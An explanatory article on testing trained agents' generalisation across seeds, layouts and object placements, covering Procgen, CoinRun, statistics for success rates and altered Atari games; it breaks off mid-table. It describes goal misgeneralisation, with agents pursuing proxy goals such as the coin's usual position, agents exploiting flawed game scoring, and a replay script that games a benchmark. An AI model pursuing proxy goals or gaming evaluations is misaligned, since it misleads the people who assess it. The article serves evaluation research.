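# Testing whether an agent's behaviour holds when seeds, layouts and object placements change

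## What a generalisation test varies and what it measures

A generalisation test measures how a trained agent behaves in situations that were not in its training. The tester freezes the agent so that it stops learning, changes something in its surroundings, such as the map or the position of an object, and records whether the agent still does what its designers wanted. Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. For years, researchers in reinforcement learning mostly scored agents in the same environment they had trained in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this practice with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), where test data must not overlap with training data. They cite agents that failed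 after slight changes to the environment, or even when only its random seed changed.

A few terms recur throughout. A *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. In practice it is usually a neural network, and a *checkpoint* is one saved set of that network's weights, the thing a tester actually runs. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. At each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and the *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

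$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze whose only reward is 1 at the goal. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that takes about 15 steps gets a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 gets 0.84. Without discounting, a task that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise has an average return equal to the success rate, which is what most tests report.

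### An environment as a family of levels

A *level* is one concrete instance of an environment, with its layout, objects and starting positions fixed. "A maze game" therefore names a family of levels, and Kirk and colleagues formally treat an environment as such a family. They call the seed, ID or list of parameters that identifies each level its context. The context stays the same throughout an episode and determines everything about the level except which actions are available. It can fix the walls, object positions and starting point, as well as how the world responds to an action, what the agent sees and what earns reward.

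Write $\theta$ for a level and $\Lambda$ for a probability distribution over levels. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ gets on average in level $\theta$, and its performance on the whole family is

$$V(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\,[V(\pi;\theta)].$$

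A test estimates this average from a finite number of levels, and the estimate belongs to whichever $\Lambda$ supplied them.

What a tester can vary separately depends on how the designer indexes the family of environments. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is a single integer. Levels with consecutive numbers are no more alike than any other two, so a tester can't move just one object by changing the number. If the walls, objects and starting point have separate parameters, a tester can hold two of them fixed and vary the third, which is called a *perturbation*. Kirk and colleagues argue that environments built purely from generator seeds limit the precision of research, and they recommend combining generation with factors that the experimenter controls.

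### Three things called a seed

A seed is the starting number a computer uses to generate random numbers, and reusing the same seed gives the same sequence. Papers on generalisation use "seed" to mean at least three different things.

The *environment seed* determines the level. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses 7 × 7 grids in which one integer fixes the walls and the positions of the agent and the objects. Running a checkpoint on many environment seeds tests whether its policy copes with other levels.

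A *training seed* fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the levels. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated runs with the same training seeds, the final weights were bit-for-bit identical. A different training seed gives a different policy from the same training procedure, so varying it shows whether the procedure is reliable. Patterson and colleagues compare a single agent to one laboratory rat and the training algorithm to the subspecies, which nobody would describe after watching one rat run a maze. Even ten agents may be too few. On a small task called PuddleWorld, roughly 5% of the agents that one standard algorithm produced did very badly, so about 60% of ten-agent samples would contain no bad agent.

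Results can also vary between runs on the same level. Many policies sample their actions from a probability distribution, some environments contain chance events, and a physical robot never faces exactly the same table setup twice. Running a checkpoint repeatedly on an unchanged level shows how reliably it solves that level. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) test agents that operate phones and computers, and insist on distinguishing this reliability from how well an agent does across different problems. Kirk and colleagues make the same distinction. A level's description could in theory include the outcome of every future chance event, but they leave these outcomes out of the context because nobody controls them in the real world.

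Reveron-Fonseca measured how much each source contributes in one small task, where the agent sees only the cells in front of it and has to pick up a red ball. He trained two kinds of network, one with a memory and one without, from 30 training seeds each on the same 64 maps. He then played every final checkpoint on 64 other maps, and replayed it three times with fresh action sampling. Across training seeds, the scores from two replays of the same weights correlated at 0.81 for the network with memory and 0.70 for the one without. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had learned the task was much less reliable, and replaying the saved checkpoints changed it for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points between the two networks requires 11 training seeds. Three replays of each checkpoint reduce that only to 9, because most of the spread between runs is a real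 difference between policies. These figures come from one task and very small networks and will not carry over directly, but anyone can repeat the decomposition elsewhere.

On physical robots, success rates can vary widely between training seeds and between repeat tests. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) covers several ways of training a low-cost arm, including SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements). After training on 100 demonstrations, one training seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had failed every attempt succeeded in 7 of 10, but the same checkpoint succeeded in only 2 of 10 when retested six days later.

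### Held-out levels, foreign levels and two kinds of failure

*Held-out levels* come from the same generator as the training levels but are not used in training. In the standard Procgen protocol, for example, an agent trains on 200 seeds and is then tested on the full range of seeds. The usual summary is the *generalisation gap*, the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. A small gap does not by itself show that an agent performs well, because, as Kirk and colleagues note, a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The gap should therefore be reported with the held-out return, and that return should be compared with the *random floor*, the return of a random policy on the same levels.

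Levels are *out of distribution* when they come from a different source than the training levels. Moving from a simulator to a real robot is a familiar example, and a game with an object in a place it never occupied during training is a milder one. Whether a level is out of distribution depends on what the agent trained on. A maze with cheese in the middle is out of distribution for a mouse that trained only with cheese in a corner, but not for one that trained with cheese everywhere.

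An agent can score poorly outside the training distribution in two ways. In a *capability failure*, it stops acting competently. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it stays competent but pursues a *proxy goal*, which led to nearly the same behaviour in training as the *intended goal* that the designers wanted and rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) draws the distinction in this form and gives it a probabilistic definition. Both can be illustrated with CoinRun, a Procgen platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Langosco and colleagues' conference slides illustrate a capability failure by changing the contrast of the image, which corrupts the agent's view of the game. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When it is moved elsewhere, the agent still clears the obstacles but generally runs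 to the end without collecting it. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation may be the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

### An invented maze

This example and its numbers are invented. A mouse has 100 steps to find a piece of cheese in a maze. It earns 1 if it touches the cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The 200 training mazes have random walls and starting points, but the cheese is always in the upper right corner. Training produces three policies. The *memoriser* has stored one working sequence of moves for each training maze and plays one of these sequences in a new maze. The *corner-seeker* goes to the upper right corner of any maze and stays there. The *cheese-seeker* looks for the cheese and goes to it. The tester runs each policy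 once on every training maze, on 200 new mazes with the cheese in the corner, and on 200 new mazes with the cheese in a random open square. On the last set, the tester also records how often the mouse ends in the corner without touching the cheese.

| Policy (invented figures) | Training mazes | New mazes, cheese in corner | New mazes, cheese moved | Cheese moved: ends in corner, no cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
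| Memoriser | 98% | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| Corner-seeker | 97% | 95% | 14% | 81% |
| Cheese-seeker | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0% |
| Random moves | 4% | 4% | 9% | 3% |

The memoriser scores highest of the three agents on the training mazes. On the held-out levels, which are new mazes with the cheese still in the corner, its score falls to the level of a random agent, a generalisation gap of 94 points. The other two agents each have a gap of 2 points. No number of extra mazes of this kind would help to tell those two apart, because the corner and the cheese are the same square in every one. Training never favoured one over the other for the same reason.

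Moving the cheese separates the cheese-seeker, which reaches it in 93% of the mazes, from the corner-seeker, which reaches it in 14%. In that 14%, the cheese happened to lie on the corner-seeker's way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call levels like these distinguishing, since the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different results there. But the success rate on the moved cheese would be a poor test on its own, because the corner-seeker scores close to the memoriser, and both score close to the random floor. That floor has risen because some of the cheese now lies near the start. The last column shows that the corner-seeker reached either the cheese or the corner in 95% of the mazes, exactly as often as before, so it is still competent, and its failure is goal misgeneralisation. The memoriser reached neither in 88%. Even the full table would not distinguish, for example, the cheese-seeker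 from a policy that heads for any yellow object.

D'Oro and colleagues built a working memoriser, a script of about one megabyte that stores the clicks and keystrokes from one successful attempt by a leading language model at each task in a benchmark. It replays them without using any input from the screen. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that always begin from the same state, the script succeeded in 71.1% of tasks and the model it copied in 70.6%. On the group's own benchmark, which varies the stored data, the visual theme and the opening screen, the script succeeded in 6.9% and the model in 45.7%. The script can beat the model because it needs only one success to copy. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts yield at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For a task the model solves half the time, three attempts yield a success to copy with probability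 7/8.

### How much a success rate can bear

A success rate from a finite number of episodes is an estimate. The textbook 95% interval for an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ independent episodes is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

For 100 successes in 200 episodes, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 57%, about 7 points either way, and halving its width takes four times as many episodes. In the invented maze, the corner-seeker's one-point lead over the cheese-seeker on the second set of mazes is not evidence of a real difference, since each rate is uncertain by about 3 points. The "95%" describes the procedure. As Patterson and colleagues explain, if one repeated the whole experiment many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

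With few episodes the formula breaks down. After 10 successes in 10 it gives an interval of zero width, as if no doubt remained. D'Oro and colleagues found in a simulation based on their own benchmark that with three attempts it covered the true rate only 25% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval instead. For $s$ successes in $n$ episodes, with $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

$$\frac{s + z^2/2 \pm z\sqrt{s(n-s)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}.$$

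*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, lists this interval for every possible outcome of ten trials. Five successes are compatible with a true success rate of 24% to 76%, and ten with a rate of 72% or higher. For the robot arm that scored 7 of 10 and then 2 of 10, the intervals are 40% to 89% and 6% to 51%. They overlap, so luck may account for the whole difference.

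When a test finds no failures, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of independent trials. The bound comes from setting $(1-p)^n$, the probability that all $n$ trials succeed when the true failure rate is $p$, equal to 0.05 and solving for a small $p$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported series of more than 30 patients without complications. If an agent has no failures on 300 independent levels, its failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, but the test could easily have missed a rarer failure.

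Repeated episodes on the same level are not independent samples of levels, so three hundred episodes on ten levels are still a sample of ten levels. The uncertainty caused by differences between levels shrinks only when the tester adds more levels. For Reveron-Fonseca's network without memory, differences in difficulty between maps leave an uncertainty of about 7 points either way on a sample of 64 maps, before any other source of error is counted. Adding training seeds cannot reduce the uncertainty of a claim about new maps below that level, and he advises using more maps for such claims. Tasks that share an application or a layout also tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not fully independent either. In the simulation by D'Oro and colleagues, 95% intervals that allowed only for chance variation between repeated attempts contained the true benchmark score 17% of the time.

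An interval also covers only the sources of chance that the tester sampled. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, states that its Wilson intervals apply to the evaluated policy and leave out variation between training seeds. The same restriction applies to layouts. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies for a simulated car and counted an episode as a failure if the policy missed the task or exceeded a safety limit. One policy failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes on the nominal layouts, which put an upper bound of 5.1% on its failure rate there. It failed in 18.9% of episodes on mildly randomised layouts and 15.8% on strongly randomised ones. Another policy's failure rate rose from 19.5% on the nominal layouts to 90.9% on the mildly randomised ones, and all of those failures came from exceeding the safety limit alone. The 5.1% bound was valid for the nominal layouts,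 but running more episodes on them would not have revealed the failure rates on the randomised ones.

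## Unseen levels from the same generator: CoinRun and Procgen

Held-out levels are the mildest test of generalisation, since only the environment seed changes. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun for this kind of test.

### CoinRun and its curve

CoinRun's generator always produces the same level from a given seed. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, each with equal probability. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The character starts at the far left, and the coin is at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and time runs out after 1,000 steps.

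There are $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) seeds. Even an agent given a new level every episode saw only about 2 million levels in training, so a random test seed had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing one of them. Repeats are more likely with smaller generators. Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, also used SimpleCrossing, a grid task with so few possible layouts that a new seed may reproduce a training level. They added random noise to the agent's observations so that no test observation exactly matched a training one, but the wall layout could still be one seen in training.

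To measure how much variety an agent needs, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on an unlimited supply of levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They ran the experiment five times with a small image-processing network and five times with a deeper one, drawing new training sets each time. The table gives the percentage of levels on which the agents collected the coin, for some of the training sets.

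| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks mastered their training levels but failed on a third of the new ones. The amount of training was the same throughout, so the improvement further down the table comes from the variety of the levels. The table also shows that networks with similar generalisation gaps can perform differently on new levels. The small network trained on 16,000 levels has a gap of 1.7 points and the deeper one trained on 4,000 has a gap of 1.8, yet the deeper network solves 8 points more of the new levels.

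These thresholds are historical results, and they varied with the network, the training method and the game. Taking random actions during training, for example, raised scores on new levels more than any standard remedy from supervised learning that the group tried. In a maze game where the agent saw only the 9 × 9 patch of squares around it, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, they still did 12 percentage points worse on new mazes, and the gap closed only at around 128,000.

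### From one game to sixteen

CoinRun is a single game, so its results might not have applied to other games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made it the first of 16 games in Procgen. The others include mazes, space shooters and a game in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. In every game, the agent sees a 64 × 64 colour image and chooses from the same 15 actions, so one training program works for the whole suite. The agent trains on 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy setting, and then plays levels from the full range of seeds. Researchers still use this protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests from level 200 upwards, so the two sets don't overlap.

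In almost every game, agents overfitted to small training sets, as they had in CoinRun, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. According to OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels in every game before they generalised at all. In many games, a larger training set eventually raised the score on the training levels as well. Cobbe and colleagues think a varied set works as an unplanned curriculum, since skills learned on some levels help with others.

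The Procgen paper also reports an experiment in which agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly imitating the older Atari benchmarks. The agent moved to the next level each time it succeeded, and any failure ended the episode. In most games, it became competent at the first several levels and its training score climbed steadily. When the same agent was tested on the levels in random order, its performance showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general, which the training curve alone would not have revealed.

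*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers created four extra games to evaluate the entries. This tests whether a training method works on a new game, rather than whether one trained policy works on a new level.

### Two ways to read the same weights

A policy for a Procgen game outputs a probability for each of the 15 actions. The tester can either draw an action at random according to those probabilities (*sampled* evaluation) or always take the most probable action (*greedy* evaluation). The choice hardly matters if the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, but Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that it matters a great deal for many policies.

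He trained agents on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, using two kinds of image-processing network and three training seeds each, which gives six checkpoints per game. He then ran each checkpoint with both rules on the training levels and on 100 held-out levels. Each result uses 384 episodes in three batches, and a policy choosing uniformly among the 15 actions played the same batches to provide a random baseline. He had to fix the batches because Procgen otherwise picks the test levels with an unseeded generator. In one comparison between the two networks, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the batch of levels.

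The table gives his average returns on held-out levels. The last column compares the sampled policy with the floor, corrected for testing eight games at once.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Sampled gap (training minus held-out) | Sampled policy against floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | above |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | +1.22 | above |
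| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | +1.58 | unresolved |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | +0.02 | above |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | +1.55 | above |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | +0.59 | above |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | +0.34 | unresolved |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | +1.54 | unresolved |

In Miner, a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds and then heads for an exit. The trained policies score five times the floor with sampled actions, but the same weights score about half the floor with greedy actions, and all six checkpoints fall below it. In FruitBot, however, greedy actions did better for all six checkpoints, so no correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other.

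An invented corridor shows how this can happen. An agent has to advance ten squares, and in every square it can step forward, step back or push against the side wall, which does nothing. Its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45. If $f$ is the probability of a step forward and $b$ of a step back, the expected number of steps to get from square $k$ to the next one is

$$e_k = \frac{1}{f} + \frac{b}{f}\,e_{k-1}, \qquad e_0 = \frac{1}{f},$$

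because stepping back from the first square also does nothing. Adding up the ten terms gives about 38 steps for the sampled policy and 165 for an agent that picks each action a third of the time. The greedy policy pushes against the wall until time runs out. It has discarded everything the policy had learned about going forward, and also the randomness that would eventually have carried even an ignorant agent to the end.

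Keshari thinks that something like this happened in Miner and Heist, but he also tested another explanation. In many games, several of the 15 actions have the same effect. Miner has three equivalent leftward moves, so a policy that favours going left might split its probability among them. The single most probable action could then be a different move with a lower total probability. Keshari therefore added up the probabilities of equivalent actions and chose the largest total. This changed the kind of action chosen in 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores stayed below the floor. The result supports the first explanation but doesn't settle it, because his grouping missed actions that are equivalent only in certain situations.

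Keshari audited the public code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to see how their agents choose actions during evaluation. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents, the same family as his own. Nine of the eleven don't explicitly choose a rule where they run the evaluation; three inherit sampling from a default setting and six from the training loop. Those six also report a running average over recent episodes during training, which mixes several versions of the policy and so doesn't describe any single checkpoint. Keshari does not say that any published result is wrong, and every project treats its training and held-out levels alike. But a reader who downloads one of these checkpoints and runs it greedily may be evaluating a very different policy from the published one.

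### A gap near zero

CoinRun has the smallest gap in Keshari's table, 0.02. A coin is worth 10, so his agents collected it on 57.4% of training levels and 57.2% of new ones, a gap of 0.2 percentage points. The deeper 2019 network, trained on 16,000 levels, had a gap of 0.3 points, with success rates of 98.0% and 97.8%. The two versions of the game differ somewhat, but in both, subtracting one score from the other removes whatever they have in common, including the level of skill. Even a policy that has learned nothing has an expected gap of zero if the two sets of levels are equally hard for it.

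The floor puts the missing information back. Write $R$ for a policy's return and $F$ for the random floor on the same levels. Then

$$R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{test}} = (R_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{train}}) - (R_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{test}}) + (F_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{test}}).$$

For CoinRun this gives 0.02 = 2.80 − 2.44 − 0.34. Keshari's agents beat random play by 2.80 on the training levels and by 2.44 on the held-out levels, so most of what they learned carried over. The last term is the random policy's own gap, which is negative because random play did slightly better on the held-out levels. With 384 episodes on each set, that difference could easily be chance. For Heist, where the agent has to collect keys and open locks in a maze to reach a gem, the same sum is 1.54 = 0.88 + 0.27 + 0.39. A quarter of that gap is present even in random play, and the agents scored 0.27 below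 random play on the held-out levels.

Heist is also an example of a gap growing with no change on new levels. Keshari trained further agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. Their return reached 6.94 on training levels, far above the floor of 3.54, but was 3.00 on held-out levels, where the floor was 3.15. The gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94 purely because return on the training levels improved.

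A random policy is a weak baseline, as Keshari acknowledges. Cobbe and colleagues used a stricter one for their normalised scores, $(R-R_{\min})/(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$, where $R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy trained with the image blanked out. In CoinRun that blind policy gets 5, so it reaches the coin on half the levels, presumably by running right and jumping. Keshari's 5.72 is well above the random policy's 3.28 but only slightly above 5, and one of his two networks averaged only 5.10. In Dodgeball his agents beat random play but score below the blind policy. He used much less training than is standard, so these scores reflect early checkpoints and small training budgets, not the best that agents can do in these games.

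### No significant difference is not equivalence

Heist gives a reward of 10 for the gem and nothing otherwise, so the mean returns imply that the sampled policies completed about 29% of held-out levels and random play about 32%. The difference in return is −0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to +0.31. The interval includes zero but also differences that a researcher might care about, so the data don't establish that the policies are no better than chance on new levels. An ordinary significance test shows whether the data contradict the assumption of no difference. When they don't, the difference may be tiny or the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

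An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least that large, and the data have to rule this out in both directions:

$$\text{reject both}\quad \Delta \le -\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta \ge \delta.$$

This is the "two one-sided tests" procedure, and the result depends on the larger of the two p-values. Keshari set $\delta$ at a tenth of the floor or 0.25, whichever is greater. For Heist, $\delta$ is 0.315, or about 3 percentage points of completed levels.

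The standard errors of the policy's return and of the floor, 0.21 and 0.24, combine to about 0.32. The observed difference of −0.27 is only 0.045 above the lower limit of −0.315, or 0.14 standard errors, which gives the p-value of 0.45 that Keshari reports. The Heist policies are therefore neither significantly different from random play nor demonstrably equivalent to it, and he labels them "not distinguishable". The test could not have shown equivalence with this much data, because at the 5% level the margin has to exceed roughly 1.65 standard errors, or 0.53, even if the observed difference is zero. Reducing the standard error enough for a margin of 0.315 would take nearly three times as much data, in runs as well as episodes.

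BigFish and BossFight are unresolved for another reason. In both games, all six checkpoints score above the floor, but the two networks differ so much (0.37 and 2.35 in BossFight) that the average is very uncertain, and six runs are too few to resolve it. Keshari states that he wrote down his tests and margins only after a first look at the data. Changing the test moved BigFish and BossFight into the unresolved group but did not change the Miner and Heist results.

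### Levels from a different generator

A stricter test keeps the task but uses levels from outside the generator. In an early example, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on generated levels of four arcade games and tested them on levels that people had designed (*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*). In Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, their best agents won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five human-designed ones. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems under fire, agents scored about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. The group interpreted these results to mean that variety prevents an agent from memorising levels but can leave it overfitted to the generator.

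Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, ran the comparison systematically for a simulated wheeled robot that navigates with a laser scanner. They wrote four map generators. *Sparse* scatters obstacles in open space, *maze* builds narrow right-angled corridors, *graph* connects random points with passages that meet at odd angles, and *tile* assembles warehouses, caverns and labyrinths from matching pieces. They trained one policy on each generator and a fifth on all four, with three training seeds each, and tested every policy on 1,000 new maps from each generator. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over the training seeds.

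| Trained on | Tested on sparse | Tested on maze | Tested on graph | Tested on tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tile | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

For the four specialists, the diagonal of this table gives the ordinary held-out test results, on unseen maps of the type each was trained on. The sparse policy does best on this test, with 99.5% success, but on mazes it drives straight at the goal and crashes in 96.7% of attempts. The maze policy transfers much better to sparse maps, but it is used to travelling fast between walls, and in open space it tends to overshoot the goal and circle it until time runs out. Both are capability failures, since the robot still heads for the right place but can't get there.

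The policy trained on all four generators is clearly the most reliable on average, at 91.5%. Unlike the other policies in the table, it had trained on every generator it was tested on, so all four of its scores are for held-out environments from familiar generators. Jestel and colleagues did not train on three generators and test on the fourth. Their closest test to that was running the combined policy on a physical robot without retraining. The robot crossed a cluttered room with kinds of obstacle the policy had never met, but in a maze-like layout it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal.

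An agent can still perform well when the generator changes. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a maze solver made of a grid of identical cells that each update from their surroundings. Its designers trained it on one type of 30 × 30 maze and tested it on 1,000 mazes from a generator with different wall density and corridor shapes. It found a valid path in all of them and an optimal one in 99.4%. The solver sees the whole map, so its task is easier than that of a robot with a scanner, but the result shows that it had not merely fitted the look of the training mazes.

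### Regularities that every level shares

CoinRun has the same limitation as the invented mazes with the cheese in the corner. The coin is at the far right on all 4.3 billion seeds, so a policy that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand end have the same return, the same generalisation gap and the same margin over the random floor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe such a training distribution as a mixture in which the proportion $\alpha$ of levels that distinguish the two policies is zero. Researchers had to modify the game to move the coin before they could tell the policies apart.

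Some shared regularities are much harder to spot than the position of a coin. Procgen's maze game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. In a maze without loops, an agent that always follows the wall on its left will eventually pass every open square, including the one with the cheese. Given enough time, wall-following would therefore succeed on every level, as would looking for cheese, and testing on more seeds would not show that wall-following can fail in a maze with a loop. Switching generators helps only if the new one breaks the regularity. All four of the robot's map generators, for example, guarantee a passable route to the goal, so the table above cannot show what any of the policies would do if there were none.

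A tester who can set only the seed also cannot choose which combinations of features are new. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulated world with separate controls for friction and gravity. In training, either one can vary between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. Setting both to 0.5 then tests a new combination of familiar values, and setting friction to 0.2 tests a value outside the training range. In a game that offers only a seed, the tester can decide only how many levels to train on, and it is difficult to check whether a test level contains a combination the agent has not seen.

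## Altered Atari games, including easier ones

When a robot that trained in open space crashes in a maze, it may have learned something too narrow, or mazes may simply be harder. Every perturbation test faces this confound. Write $V^*(\theta)$ for the best return that any policy could get on level $\theta$. A policy's *regret* on that level is $V^*(\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$, the return it fails to collect. If $b$ is the original game and $c$ the changed one, then

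$$V(\pi;b) - V(\pi;c) = [V^*(b) - V^*(c)] + [\text{regret}(c) - \text{regret}(b)].$$

The left side is the observed drop in score. On the right, the first bracket is the part of the drop due to the game, and the second is the part due to the policy. If the change makes the game easier, so that the best possible score stays the same or rises, the first bracket is zero or negative. The policy's regret must then have grown by at least as much as the score dropped.

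Nobody knows $V^*$ for most games, so researchers judge a changed game's difficulty by how well people play it, or by how well a new agent does after training on it. Some tests of language-model agents avoid this problem by rotating or mirroring a map, which leaves the difficulty unchanged.

### Editing a game while it runs

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, is the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning. The games have no level generator, and their source code is proprietary. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes them by overwriting the console's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane road, writing zeros into the memory cells for the cars' colours (77 to 86) turns every car black, and writing a single number into all the cells that control their movement (33 to 43) makes the cars drive in formation.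 The 2024 release had 50 variations on 16 games, and a year later there were more than 224 on 33 games.

This method works well for removing or freezing things, but it can't make every change. In Kangaroo, a climbing game, it can stop the monkeys from appearing but can't move the ladders, because their positions are not in memory. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote more than 45 of the games from scratch. They trained agents on the original versions of 15 games and tested them on modified versions, where the agents mostly scored lower and only rarely scored higher.

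### Two checks on difficulty

Delfosse and colleagues used both checks in their 2024 experiments. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train some agents on the original games and others on the changed ones. At least three people per game practised on the original and then played both versions. The table gives average scores.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | Same PPO, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
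|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after hitting the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Boxing: only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
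| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The score of an agent trained on the changed game is a lower bound on the best possible score. In one-armed Boxing, a score of about 82 is attainable, so the original agent's regret is at least 80, even though people found this version harder. In Pong, the regret is at least 31, and difficulty cannot explain drops of this size in either game.

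For Kangaroo and Donkey Kong the bound is zero, which is uninformative, but people did score in both games, so points were available. In the original Kangaroo the player is supposed to climb to her joey, but agents learn to punch monkeys, which scores about 4.5 times as much. Removing the monkeys removes a danger but also the agent's source of points, so the best possible score may have fallen even though people did better. The zero shows that the agent had never learned to reach the joey, but it isn't evidence of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had pursued what the flawed scoring rewarded. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the dangers and started the kangaroo on a random floor, often closer to the joey, newly trained agents did learn to reach it.

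### More agents and more people

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the comparison with six training algorithms, using publicly available checkpoints for most of them. They argue that a change is a fair test of what an agent has learned only if people score at least as well after it. The table gives the scores before and after each change for random play, people, PPO and IMPALA, which uses a more complex network.

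| Game and change | Random play | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stopped | 0 → 0.5 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
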